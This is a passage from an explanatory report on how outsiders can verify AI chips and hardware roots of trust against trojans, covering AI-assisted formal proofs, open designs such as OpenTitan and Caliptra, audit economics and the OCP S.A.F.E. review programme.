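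The team tested ATLAS on three chip designs from HACK@DAC, a hardware hacking contest, with 48 known weaknesses in total. It identified 39 and wrote correct properties for 33. Without the threat database, GPT-5 identified only 13. The contest bugs have been public for years, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training, but the score of 13 suggests that it could not identify most of them from memory alone. Five of the 48 had no reference answer, and the team assumed that its own answers were correct.

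Most of ATLAS's failures came where the documents did not say what the chip should do. In one design's debug port, ATLAS found a hard-coded key and a way to write data without the password. But it missed a fault in how the chip resets the flag that records whether someone has entered the password, because the documents did not specify the reset. An outside auditor, who would probably have fewer documents than the vendor, might get worse results. All three designs were known to be faulty, so the test does not show how many false alarms ATLAS would raise on a sound one.

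Finding 33 of 48 weaknesses is useful to a vendor that wants fewer bugs, but a customer who needs to know that a chip has no hidden functions would want a more complete guarantee. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) comes closer to that. An out-of-order processor rearranges instructions to save time, but programs must get only results that its published instruction rules allow. The paper proves this for a design with several such processors sharing memory. The proof covers all the processor behaviour visible to software, so it would exclude any trojan that made a program's results break the rules, whatever the trigger.

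AI agents wrote most of the proof scripts. They could change intermediate steps, but needed human approval to change the agreed hardware design or specifications. The researchers then reviewed about 500 lines of definitions that the agents had written. One agent found an error in the specification, which had dropped information needed to keep the processors' views of memory consistent. The agents also helped write the hardware design, in a framework meant for proofs, so the result does not show that they could write such proofs for an existing commercial chip.

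One person can now use this approach to develop a processor and send it for manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey spent five weeks directing AI agents on consumer subscriptions. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor, and Hickey sent the processor for manufacture on a shared production run. No human wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs.

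Most existing chips are written in RTL, which proof assistants cannot read directly. *Rtl2lean* translates it into Lean so that a language model can prove properties of it. *CircuitProver* (2026) adds a library of reusable circuit proofs, and *QiMeng-TheoremV* (November 2026) is aimed at large designs. The three main suppliers of chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all sell AI agents. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the older tools still check these agents' work.

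### What a proof leaves to trust

As proofs get cheaper, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now in specifications, models and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal methods but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", since systems that carry it can still have bugs. A vendor that chooses which properties to prove could truthfully advertise many proofs while leaving out an important property, such as one about the debug port.

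AI can suggest properties, but it makes mistakes that a proof checker won't always catch. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) lists wrong signal names and missing timing constraints among the common failures of earlier systems. A property that names the wrong signal may still be true, in which case the tool will prove it.

Proofs also leave a gap when a supplier will not show the vendor the code of a licensed block. The vendor then has to assume how the block behaves, so the proof would not cover a trojan inside it.

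When JasperGold reports that a property holds, an outsider has to trust the result or obtain a licence and rerun the tool. Anyone can recheck a Lean or Rocq proof with free software, but the proof is about a translation of the design, and an error in the translation could hide a flaw. Someone must also show that the netlist matches the RTL. Hickey did this with a SAT solver, and some solvers can produce proofs that a simpler program can check. None of these checks covers the layout or the foundry's work.

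### Who gains from cheap proofs

Vendors gain first because they already have the design files. If they shared those files, customers and auditors could gain more from proofs than from most other evidence. An auditor can recheck a proof with the design, the proof and computing time, whether the proof came from the vendor, a rival or an AI model. Rechecking a microscope inspection takes chips, equipment and a person to judge the doubtful cells. With proofs, the scarce skill is choosing which properties to prove and reading the definitions they depend on, which might suit a small expert group better than a large laboratory.

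Customers could also pool that work. An industry body or a regulator could publish a standard list of properties for a root of trust and ask every vendor to prove them. Tashdid and colleagues have already published their threat database. But a saboteur could learn from a public list which properties a trojan must not break, so auditors might want to add properties of their own after the design is final.

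The same tools also make it cheaper to look for flaws to exploit. An attacker can use the same counterexample that an engineer would use to fix a design. In software, flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed. On a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities by 2 November and knew of 629 patches. Chips are harder to repair than software, because a firmware update can work around some flaws but cannot change the circuits.

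*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, another verification company, replies that if AI makes proofs cheap enough, developers can show that a vulnerability is absent instead of racing to patch it. This argument is stronger for new chips than for software already in use. A chip vendor can run the tools before manufacture, when it can still fix a flaw by editing the RTL, and it usually has design files that attackers lack. The argument is much weaker for chips already in data centres. If a vendor finds a flaw in an old design that firmware cannot work around, it can only tell customers to restrict how they use the chip or replace it. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason not to look for such flaws.

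## How much of a chip must be public for outsiders to check it?

A vendor can run the proofs and inspections described so far because it has the design files. Outsiders can repeat a check only if the files it needs are public, and each kind of file allows a different check.

| What is published | Who controls it | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | The vendor, except for licensed blocks | Whether the design has flaws or hidden functions |
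| Netlist | The vendor, except for licensed blocks | Whether the conversion from RTL added anything, and whether some defences against side channels work |
| Layout file | The vendor draws it, but the foundry's confidentiality terms cover it | Whether photographs of a chip match the drawing |
| Process design kit | The foundry | Whether the layout file matches the netlist |
| Firmware | The vendor and its suppliers | What the chip runs at start-up |
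| Tests and results | The vendor | What the engineers tested and, with the RTL, whether the results are repeatable |

To connect a physical chip with its RTL, an outsider has to follow the whole chain from RTL to netlist to layout file to photograph. The chain usually breaks between the netlist and the layout file. With the RTL alone, an outsider could show that a design is clean but not that anyone manufactured it.

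Firmware is easier to make public. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, an outsider can calculate the hash that should appear in an attestation, instead of accepting the vendor's list of approved values. Vendors don't always allow this. Flashbots notes, for example, that the public cannot audit the microcode behind Intel's secure-computing features.

### Why a willing vendor may be unable to publish

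A process design kit reveals a lot about how a foundry makes chips, so foundries give it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement also covers any layout file drawn with the kit, so even a vendor that designed every circuit itself would need the foundry's permission to publish the layout.

Few vendors design every circuit in their chips. According to Flashbots, they often license parts such as memory controllers and clock circuits from firms like Cadence, Synopsys and Rambus, and cannot legally release them. Some blocks come as finished layouts with no code. The foundry sometimes inserts these itself, and the vendor never sees them, according to a talk transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Pitfalls and approaches to open-source security on semiconductors*. Such a vendor doesn't have a complete layout file to publish.

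Foundries have opened a few kits for old processes. *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* describes one that Google and the foundry SkyWater released in 2020 for a 130 nm process, a size that dates from 2001. Some technical details remain hidden. Flashbots estimates that making a chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much and make it five to ten times worse in speed or power use. Large features are easier to photograph, but also easier for a thief to probe for keys. Flashbots argues that foundries would lose little by opening their 28 nm kits, since the technology is no longer new. Huang is less hopeful, and estimates in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* that competitive chips from a fully open supply chain could be more than a decade away.

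### OpenTitan and Caliptra in 2026

Two projects have opened as much of a root of trust as these restrictions allow. Google launched the first, OpenTitan, in 2019, and the British non-profit lowRISC maintains it. Dominic Rizzo, one of OpenTitan's founders, told Electronic Design's *Open for Business* (2024) that "we make open what it's feasible to make open".

Companies may use OpenTitan's open-source RTL, software and tools in proprietary products without publishing their own additions, according to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night and posts the results on a public dashboard. It reports that the tests exercise more than 90% of the design, a measure called coverage. High coverage is good evidence against honest mistakes but weaker evidence against sabotage. A trojan could be in the untested part of the design, or in code that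 the tests run without supplying the trojan's trigger.

lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists the closed parts, which include the foundry's memories and power circuits, some vendor software, and analog circuits such as tamper sensors and the entropy source. The entropy source may matter most, because it supplies the random numbers a chip uses to make keys. If a saboteur replaced its electrical noise with a sequence calculated from a secret number, they could work out the keys. The output could still pass statistical tests for randomness, and reading the public RTL would not reveal the substitution.

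The chip maker Nuvoton began producing OpenTitan chips in February 2025. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the chips were in commercially available Chromebooks and would reach Google's data centres later that year. lowRISC says that the company Rivos has announced an OpenTitan subsystem for its server chips. Nobody sells the chips on the open market, so an independent inspector who wanted samples would probably have to buy Chromebooks and take them apart. One advantage is that the vendor wouldn't choose the samples.

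The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC worked with Google and lowRISC to attack production OpenTitan chips in its laboratory. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the team tried to extract keys by measuring side channels and to disrupt the chip with lasers. The tools are public, so another laboratory can repeat the attacks. The tests address key theft by someone who has the chip in hand, but not whether the silicon matches the RTL.

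Caliptra, the other project, is a block that vendors build into a larger chip, such as a processor, a GPU or a drive controller. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded it in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's website, states that each release comes with its code, tests, coverage reports and validation results, and that outside firms carry out formal verification. Other firms can examine it too, and Caspia Technologies, which sells a tool for analysing RTL, gave some details of its own audit of Caliptra in an announcement carried by SemiWiki (2026). Anyone may contribute, but *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, explains that the four founders settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

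According to Caliptra's specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The storage company ScaleFlux has announced a drive controller that TechPowerUp reported as the first to include Caliptra. ScaleFlux planned to send customers samples of a newer one in late 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026). In each case the open block sits inside a closed chip, and buyers have to take the vendor's word that it matches the published version.

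### Why a root of trust and not a whole AI chip?

The answer depends partly on size. Bryankel counts 1,640,145 logic gates in Caliptra, which is 6.6 million transistors at about four per gate. The figure usually given for NVIDIA's H100 is 80 billion transistors, about 12,000 times as many.

Commercial interests matter at least as much. AMD and NVIDIA compete on how fast their chips calculate, and publishing the circuits that do the calculations would help rivals copy them. They have less reason to compete over the root of trust. About 62% of Caliptra's logic handles cryptography and keys, and much of this follows public standards. Speed also matters less for a root of trust. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra works only during start-up and upgrades, so it has no measurable effect on a system's efficiency. An AI chip built entirely from open parts, however, would be at a serious disadvantage,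 because open designs for memory and data connections perform far worse than licensed ones.

A vendor could not make a whole accelerator's design public on its own, because several manufacturers supply the parts. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a technical report on hardware for verifying AI agreements, therefore propose adding a small open processor to a closed accelerator. In their preferred design, data going in and out of the accelerator passes through this processor, which can check claims about use without relying on data reported by the accelerator. They warn that spreading the checking circuits throughout the accelerator would make them harder to disable but also harder to audit. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the circuits in separate blocks whose designs the vendor can publish.

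This works only if nothing important can bypass the open part. A processor that controls every connection could do more than a root of trust that only signs reports, but outsiders would still need to check that no other connection exists.

### Checking without publishing everything

Suppose that the RTL and netlist are public and that the layout file and process design kit must stay secret. Somebody still has to establish two facts:

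layout = PlaceRoute(netlist, kit)

compare(photograph, layout) = true

The first means that the drawing results from placing and wiring the public netlist, and the second means that a photographed chip matches the drawing. If both are true, the photograph can serve as a reference for checking other chips, and nobody has to publish the drawing.

**A committee with confidential access.** In the simplest arrangement Flashbots describes, the foundry gives both secret files to several trusted inspectors, who make the comparison and certify the photograph. Flashbots thinks one honest member should be enough. That would require every member to sign, so that the honest one could refuse, but then any member could also block a sound chip. Because the foundry chooses the committee, outsiders have to trust that it picked at least one person who is both honest and competent.

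**A cryptographic proof.** A SNARK is a short proof that someone ran a calculation correctly, and it can keep the inputs secret. The party with the files could use one to prove both facts without showing the files to anybody. Outsiders would still have to trust that the photograph shows a real chip and that the kit is genuine. A dishonest party could invent a kit in which the drawing of a simple gate includes a trojan, and the proof would still be valid. The foundry could prevent this by publishing a hash of the real kit, but outsiders would still have to trust the foundry's kit. SNARKs also take a lot of computing, although each design would need only a few. Running the comparison inside a secure processor would take less computing, but outsiders would have to trust another closed chip.

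Foundries may oppose both arrangements. A foundry that wants to keep a layout secret probably doesn't want the public to have a photograph that provably resembles it. Flashbots warns that design teams could lose access to advanced processes if they tried.

**A limit on hidden logic.** Huang has suggested a method that needs no access to the secret files. If a region has area A, the process can fit at most D gates into each unit of area, and the public netlist accounts for G gates there, then the number of hidden gates is at most

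D × A − G

Suppose D is 1.6 million gates per square millimetre and a one-square-millimetre block has 1.5 million known gates. The block could then hold up to 100,000 hidden gates, and a trigger that recognises a 64-bit value needs little more than 100. Reducing the spare room to 100 gates would require a density limit within one part in 15,000 of the block's actual density. Dividing the block into small regions and using infrared photographs to find the empty space would help, but an outsider would then need to know roughly which gates belong in each region.

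The outsider also has to trust the value of D. Flashbots argues that a foundry able to pack gates more tightly would earn more by advertising this than by saving it for trojans. That is plausible for an ordinary foundry, but less so for one under government orders. Nobody has yet developed proofs of such limits, and such proofs would not catch a trojan that only changes doping. The method looks more promising for blocks of memory, which are large enough to show up in an infrared photograph. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* explains that a few kilobytes of hidden memory could stay switched off until software sent a secret sequence, so a software search would almost certainly miss it.

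**A public log of firmware** addresses a different problem, which is that a vendor could send one customer a special version of the firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a conference talk proposing such a log for the firmware of controllers that manage servers. People could add entries to the log but not change or remove them. Each software package would have its own entry, and the chip would measure each package separately. The system would hash the measurements in pairs and keep hashing the results in pairs until one value remained. With 1,024 packages, ten further hashes are enough to show that a particular package is included in that value.

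A secret version would then either appear in the log, where others could notice it, or be missing, and a careful customer would reject it. Customers still have to trust that the log's operator shows everyone the same log, that somebody examines the entries, and that the chip's measurements are accurate. A log can show that two customers received the same firmware, but that firmware could still contain a backdoor.

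### Does secrecy make chips safer?

Chip certification gives vendors reasons to keep designs secret. Most secure hardware is evaluated under Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products. Flashbots notes that to reach the EAL5+ level, a developer needs security controls that "protect the confidentiality and integrity" of the design. According to bunniestudios, the way evaluators score attacks also discourages openness. They judge how hard a flaw is to find and exploit, so as Huang understands it, a flaw in a published design earns a worse score than the same flaw in a secret one. lowRISC says that OpenTitan's designers nevertheless intended the design to meet Common Criteria requirements, but that certifying a chip based on it still takes considerable effort. lowRISC offers paying members documentation to help.

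The scoring makes some sense, because an attacker who has to reconstruct a design from photographs needs time, equipment and skill, and some will give up. Publishing a design also makes it easier to copy. But secrecy is a weak defence against a government that can afford the microscopes, and governments are among the most likely to plant or exploit a trojan. Ordinary buyers can't afford to reconstruct the design, so secrecy keeps more from them than from the strongest attackers. Bellemare cites Kerckhoffs' principle, a much older rule that a system should stay secure as long as its keys are secret, even if the enemy obtains its design.

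Huang's own chip, the Baochip-1x, shows how openness can help buyers. It shares its silicon with a Crossbar security chip, and much of the RTL is public. In a comment on Huang's announcement, a reader named zach pointed out that the encryption circuit seemed to use an old form of masking. Masking splits secret values into random parts so that power consumption does not reveal them. Researchers had shown in 2005 that this form leaks because signals arrive at slightly different times. Huang, who had not designed the circuit, thought zach could well be right and pointed to a software alternative. Crossbar later published a response defending its design choices. If the chip had been closed, buyers would probably not have known about the possible weakness.

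The reader's comment came after the foundry had made the first chips, when engineers could no longer change their circuits and any attacker could read the comment too. OpenTitan's code had been public for more than five years before production began, so outsiders had time to report flaws while engineers could still fix them. The case for openness is therefore strongest when a vendor publishes well before manufacture. Publishing the design of a chip already in millions of machines is riskier, and a vendor might reasonably let auditors review it privately first.

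Publishing a design also doesn't help much if nobody can explain what is in it. In 2000, the United States adopted a standard for digital signatures based on elliptic curves. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seed numbers used to generate the curves without saying where they came from. Everyone could read the seeds, but some people suspected that the agency had picked them to give itself a backdoor. People tried for years to reconstruct a joke phrase that an NSA employee remembered as the source. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding the phrase.

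By then the standard was more than 20 years old. The NSA could have prevented much of the suspicion by publishing the procedure along with the numbers. Chip designs contain unexplained constants too, and a vendor can record how it chose them with almost no effort.

### Evidence that a non-specialist can use

OpenTitan's dashboard and Caliptra's coverage reports are public, but few people who rely on the chips could draw a conclusion from them. "What's a banker going to do with the source code of a chip", bunniestudios asks. The banker needs a summary, and a specialist needs the files behind it to be able to show if it is wrong.

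A one-word "pass" does not meet either need. A readable summary of a chip audit should tell the buyer:

- which chip and revision the auditors examined, and which version of the design they compared it with;
- what claim they tested, in words that a buyer would use;
- how many chips they opened, and who chose them;
- which parts of the chip or its files they could not examine;
- what they found, including flaws that the vendor has not fixed;
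- what kinds of tampering their method would probably miss;
- who paid for the work, and whether anyone has repeated it.

For an imaginary chip, it might read like this:

"We bought 20 chips of revision B1 from shops in four countries and compared the root of trust on each with a certified reference photograph. We found no differences. In trials, our method missed about half of the gates that had been swapped for similar ones, and it cannot detect changes in doping. We did not examine the other 99% of each chip's area. The vendor paid for this work. A second laboratory has checked our photographs but has not opened any chips itself."

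A buyer who has never seen RTL could tell from this that the audit offers no assurance about the circuits that do most of the calculation. The auditors would also need to publish the photographs, the comparison program and the list of doubtful cells, and include a hash of each file in the summary so that nobody could replace a file unnoticed. If the vendor released a revision B2, the summary would not cover it, and a buyer could see that by comparing the revision number in the summary with the one on the chip.

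## Why do customers rarely demand proof today, and when would they?

A buyer can read an audit summary only if somebody has paid for an audit, and few customers ask for one. A well-known explanation from economics is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes markets, such as the one for used cars, where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so average quality falls and the price falls with it. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson applied this to security products. A vendor may believe that its product is secure, but buyers have no reason to take its word, so they won't pay extra.

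Suppose a sound chip is worth $30,000 to a buyer, a chip with a hidden weakness is worth $20,000, and making a chip sound costs the vendor an extra $1,000. If half the chips on sale are sound and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $25,000 for a chip. A careful vendor gets the same price as a careless one and earns $1,000 less per chip, so it has a reason to stop taking care. If every vendor stops, buyers will pay no more than $20,000, even though they would have paid the extra $1,000 for a chip they knew was sound.

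The market for AI chips is thriving because buyers can measure speed and memory and will pay for them. Akerlof's argument applies only to what they cannot measure. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* provides some evidence for it. In the article, Lee Harrison of Siemens, which sells chip design software, names defence buyers, carmakers and the largest cloud firms as the customers willing to pay for chips with a traceable history. The cloud firms want to trace the source of silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. They already suffer from this problem and can count the failures, whereas a dormant trojan causes no failures to count.

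### Waiting for someone else to pay

An audit costs about the same whether one buyer uses the result or every buyer does. If 500 buyers would each gain $200,000 from a $50 million audit, it is worth $100 million to them together. But none of them would commission it alone, and each does better by waiting for another to pay.

The largest buyers commissioned their own audits. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, describes how many data centre operators hired outside experts to check the firmware in devices they bought, and typically kept the results to themselves. According to the Open Compute Project (OCP), a non-profit through which data centre operators share hardware designs, customers often commissioned an audit when they bought a device and never repeated it, so they missed flaws that later updates introduced. A former Microsoft security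 chief, writing for the security firm IOActive (2023), recalled that Microsoft's way of working with device vendors had a "scaling problem". Large buyers were therefore paying for overlapping audits of similar devices, while small buyers usually saw no results.

Assembly firms, which package and test chips, have been slow to adopt SEMI E142, a standard for recording where on a silicon wafer each chip came from and where it ended up. Semiconductor Engineering attributes this to tight profit margins. Adoption is difficult because the assembly firm has to buy the data system, while much of the benefit goes to the companies that design and use the chips. Akerlof's argument doesn't explain the delay, because a customer can easily find out whether a supplier keeps such records.

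Customers have begun to change this by insisting. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, which sells such data systems, told Semiconductor Engineering that companies without E142 were losing business. Nitza Basoco of the test equipment maker Teradyne said that customers of a previous employer had asked for an identifier they could read from each chip. The company hesitated because it worried about exposing internal data, but agreed when the identifier became a condition of sale. The demand had come from the maker of the final product, several steps down the supply chain.

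These cases suggest that a determined customer can overcome a supplier's reluctance, at least when the request is simple. Records of a chip's origin are much cheaper than a design audit, but they don't show what is inside the chip. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a paper from a US defence industry association, found that many existing assurance methods put the burden on designers and customers instead of foundries. It concluded that stricter checking would need market incentives to spread, and that the costs of such checking were unknown.

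### What an audit might cost per chip

Since vendors publish no such costs, the inputs in this example are illustrative. A design review costs $20 million. Inspectors destroy 459 chips, enough for a 99% chance of finding an altered one if 1% of a very large batch is altered. Each chip sells for $30,000 and needs $50,000 of laboratory work. The total is

$20m + 459 × ($30,000 + $50,000) = $56.7m

| | Review | Laboratory | Destroyed chips | Total | Per chip, 1 million sold | Per chip, 10,000 sold |
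|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | $20m | $23.0m | $13.8m | $56.7m | $57 | $5,672 |
| Review and laboratory ten times cheaper | $2m | $2.3m | $13.8m | $18.1m | $18 | $1,807 |
| The same, with no chips destroyed | $2m | $2.3m | $0 | $4.3m | $4 | $430 |

Even the most expensive audit adds only 0.2% to the price of a chip that sells a million units, but it adds 19% if the chip sells 10,000. Making the review and laboratory work ten times cheaper cuts the total cost of the audit by about two-thirds, and destroyed chips then account for 76% of what remains. Further savings would have to come mostly from inspecting chips without destroying them. The last row assumes such an inspection would be as thorough as a destructive one, which is not yet true.

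The $50,000 laboratory figure is too low for a full inspection of a large AI chip, because it works out to less than $2 for each of the roughly 30,000 microscope hours estimated earlier. It is more realistic for inspecting a root of trust alone.

An outside auditor pays full price for the chips it destroys during inspection, while a vendor loses only what it spent making them. If the vendor could have sold every chip, it also loses the sale. Vendors can therefore often inspect chips more cheaply, but customers then have to trust the vendor's choice of samples.

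If the attacker has changed the foundry's masks, one inspection could be enough, and the starting total would fall to about $20.1 million. Nearly all of that would pay for the design review, so cheaper proofs would save far more than cheaper microscopes.

Many buyers may also think the risk is too small to justify the expense, especially as nobody had confirmed a hardware trojan in the wild by 2023. A buyer who would lose $1 billion from a compromised chip should pay $56.7 million for an audit only if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 5.7 percentage points, and few buyers could believe it would. If 100 such buyers split the bill equally, a reduction of 0.057 points would be enough for each.

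### S.A.F.E., a review that buyers can share

In October 2023, OCP launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or S.A.F.E., with backing from Microsoft and Google. The aim was for one review to serve every customer. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The vendor picks a reviewer from an approved list, sometimes because a customer has asked for a review, and the two agree on its scope.
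2. The reviewer studies the design and reads the source code of the firmware, including the ROM, the start-up code fixed permanently in the chip.
3. The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
4. The reviewer signs a short report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists vulnerabilities with severity scores.
5. OCP publishes the short report, while a more detailed one goes only to the vendor.

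Reviews come in three scopes. Scope 1 covers flaws in the code and architecture. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of a device that should not trust each other. Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make the chip skip a check.

An OCP S.A.F.E. review does not give a product a pass or fail, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, a guide from the review firm NCC Group (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025). A published report shows that an approved firm did the review and what it found, but buyers have to decide whether the product is good enough. To help them, OCP added a list of baseline requirements called S.O.L.I.D. in January 2026. Buyers can refer to this list instead of drafting their own for each purchase, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article promoting one company's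 review service. The list itself, published as *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026), calls for a published S.A.F.E. report and for firmware signatures that can withstand quantum computers. It does not require a product to be free of vulnerabilities. Buyers judge each vulnerability by how they plan to use the product.

The number of reviewers has grown faster than the evidence of widespread use. Three firms were approved at launch, and ivision (2026) announced in June that it was one of ten. AMD was among the first vendors to prototype a public summary, for its MI300X AI processors, and the memory maker SK hynix published one for a storage drive. NCC Group reviewed the firmware of Caliptra, the open root of trust. But almost two years after launch, AMI (2025), which makes start-up firmware, still described itself as the only independent firmware vendor with approval.

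A 2026 review of PUFrt, a block of circuitry that creates and stores keys for a root of trust, shows what a buyer gets. EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity's PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* reports that Tetrel Security completed the Scope 3 review in July and found two weaknesses. An attacker who injected faults could expose some hidden values, and might be able to make the random-number generator repeat its output. Tetrel gave each weakness a severity score of 1.0 out of 10 because exploiting it would take considerable specialist effort. The OCP approval covers only the version assessed.

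Microsoft has been able to create demand because many computers check for its signature before they run start-up firmware from other companies. Microsoft announced that, from October 2025, partners seeking this signature would need a yearly security audit. Its signing rules direct them to S.A.F.E. and call for another audit after a substantial change to the code. The rules exempt shim, a Linux start-up program with its own review board. A firmware company that wants the signature has to comply even if none of its customers has heard of S.A.F.E.

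S.A.F.E. reviews firmware and resistance to attack. Its main limit is that reviewers do not compare the silicon with the layout file and are not required to search the RTL for trojans. Bryankel argues that S.A.F.E. and attestation together remove the need to trust a single entity. That is reasonable for firmware, but buyers still have to trust the vendor and its foundry for the circuits.

Vendors also control publication. They can withhold a finding, or the whole report, while they work on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. According to Kondziela and colleagues, nothing is published unless the vendor asks. If a product has no published report, a buyer cannot tell whether the vendor is still fixing a flaw, disliked the result or never commissioned a review.

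Cost may be slowing uptake too. Reviewers work mostly by reading code, and OCP expects a review of every production version of the firmware. AI tools that find flaws or write proofs could make these repeat reviews much cheaper.

### Who is in a position to insist?

Even a buyer willing to pay needs the vendor's cooperation, and a dominant vendor can refuse. There is some evidence that vendors have done so. One stated aim of S.A.F.E. is to reduce the "competitive objections" that prevent vendors from sharing source code with testers. OCP's launch announcement named AMD, Intel and SK hynix as participants but not NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. AMD has more to gain than NVIDIA from an audit, which might win it customers from its stronger rival. But NVIDIA's absence is weak evidence that market power leads to refusal, because NVIDIA also helped found Caliptra, and a company can stay out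 of a launch for many reasons.

**Hyperscale cloud firms** have the most bargaining power. They buy in enormous quantities, and several design their own AI chips, so vendors know they could move some work elsewhere. They also have engineers who can read a detailed report. Microsoft already traces the identities of server components back to silicon manufacturing to keep rogue devices out of its cloud. However, when AI chips are scarce, even these firms may prefer earlier delivery to a better audit.

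**AI developers** also spend heavily and have a strong reason to care, because a compromised chip could leak their models' weights. Those that rent most of their chips have to press the cloud firm for proof, and the cloud firm then has to press the vendor. Their best opportunity is before they sign a long contract, because afterward they have already committed the money and written their software for a particular chip.

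**Cloud tenants** cannot open a chip or choose which one they get. They can ask for attestation or switch to another cloud, but that one may use the same chip. A group of tenants buying confidential computing, which is meant to protect data even from the cloud operator, would have more influence because the operator is selling them assurance.

Banks buy few AI chips directly, but their cloud contracts are valuable and they are used to demanding evidence from suppliers. A large bank could make a published audit a condition of its contract.

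Small buyers accept the standard terms. A firm that buys 50 chips could not pay for an audit or persuade a vendor to arrange one. It can only choose between products, which helps only if it can compare them. Governments can be among the largest buyers and can also make rules for everyone else.

### What would change if results were cheap and public?

Cheap audits would make a vendor's silence more informative. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best will do so. Buyers will then assume that the remaining sellers are worse, which gives the best of those a reason to disclose, and so on. The argument fails when proof is expensive. A vendor that sells 10,000 chips can plausibly say that it skipped an audit because the audit would have cost $5,672 per chip, but that explanation would be harder to believe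 if the cost were $4 per chip.

IFP, a US think tank, compares today's AI market to the used-car trade before the odometer, when sellers could not easily prove how far a car had been driven. Attestation, like an odometer, reassures buyers only if sellers cannot tamper with it.

Public audit results would let buyers write specific terms into contracts. A vendor could promise that every chip it delivers will match the revision examined in a named audit, disclose new findings within a fixed time, and offer refunds if a later inspection finds a difference. Without an audit, a buyer can still demand a promise that the chip is "secure", but it would be difficult to prove that the vendor had broken that promise.

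Insurers could use the results as well. If an audit cut the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 0.2% to 0.1%, the insurer's expected payout would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, and it could lower the premium. These numbers are invented, and insurers would struggle to estimate real ones without a history of known trojans. They might also refuse to cover the risk, because one flaw in a popular chip could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

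Smaller buyers would gain the most information for the least money, because they could rely on a review that a cloud firm had demanded, as long as they bought the same revision with the same firmware. They would still have to check for flaws that matter more to them than to the cloud firm. For example, a cloud operator that guards its buildings might accept a weakness that requires physical access, but a company that keeps its server in an unlocked office should not.

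Publishing audit results would also remove some of the incentive to pay for audits, since anyone could read one that someone else had bought. S.A.F.E. deals with this by having the vendor commission the review and recover the cost through its prices. Vendors gain if one review replaces several from different customers, but a reviewer paid by the vendor may not be independent.

Some checks may never get commercial funding. IFP argues that companies are unlikely to develop hardware for verifying claims about AI use on their own, and proposes a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. S.A.F.E. shows that large buyers will organise checks that protect their own data centres, but these buyers have less reason to pay for a mechanism that mainly reassures a regulator or a rival.

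Better information would not help much if a buyer has no second supplier. If an audit found a serious flaw in the only chip that runs a company's software fast enough, the company would probably still buy the chip. It could isolate the affected machines, keep its most sensitive data off them or negotiate a discount. Audits can have more effect earlier, if buyers use them to decide which chip to write their software for.

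### Would audits entrench the largest vendors?

A common objection to certification is that large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. In the cost example, a $20 million design review adds $20 to each chip for a vendor that sells a million and $2,000 for one that sells 10,000. The smaller vendor would also have to destroy nearly 5% of its chips to provide a sample of the same size. If customers made audits a condition of sale, a promising newcomer might never reach the market.

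Cheaper reviews would narrow the gap between small and large vendors. If the review cost a tenth as much, the smaller vendor would pay $200 per chip and the larger one $2. The smaller vendor would still pay 100 times as much, but $200 is less than 1% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Small vendors can also buy parts that someone has already reviewed. Design & Reuse's *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP*, a vendor announcement, says that the chip maker ASPEED has built PUFrt into its Caliptra products. ASPEED can use the published review of that block, though it still has to check that it has connected it correctly.

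A newcomer may also need an audit more than an established vendor does. Customers who cannot inspect a chip tend to choose a familiar name, and an audit gives an unfamiliar company another way to earn their trust. This works only if buyers require audits from both. If they accept the established vendor's reputation instead, the newcomer pays for an audit and remains at a disadvantage.

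## What can governments require of chip makers, and for what purposes?

Most customers have to accept a vendor's refusal to prove anything about a chip. A government can require evidence before it buys the chip, allows it on the national market or permits its export. Defence buyers and market regulators mainly want to know what is inside the chip. Export officials want evidence about its use, namely where it went after the sale.

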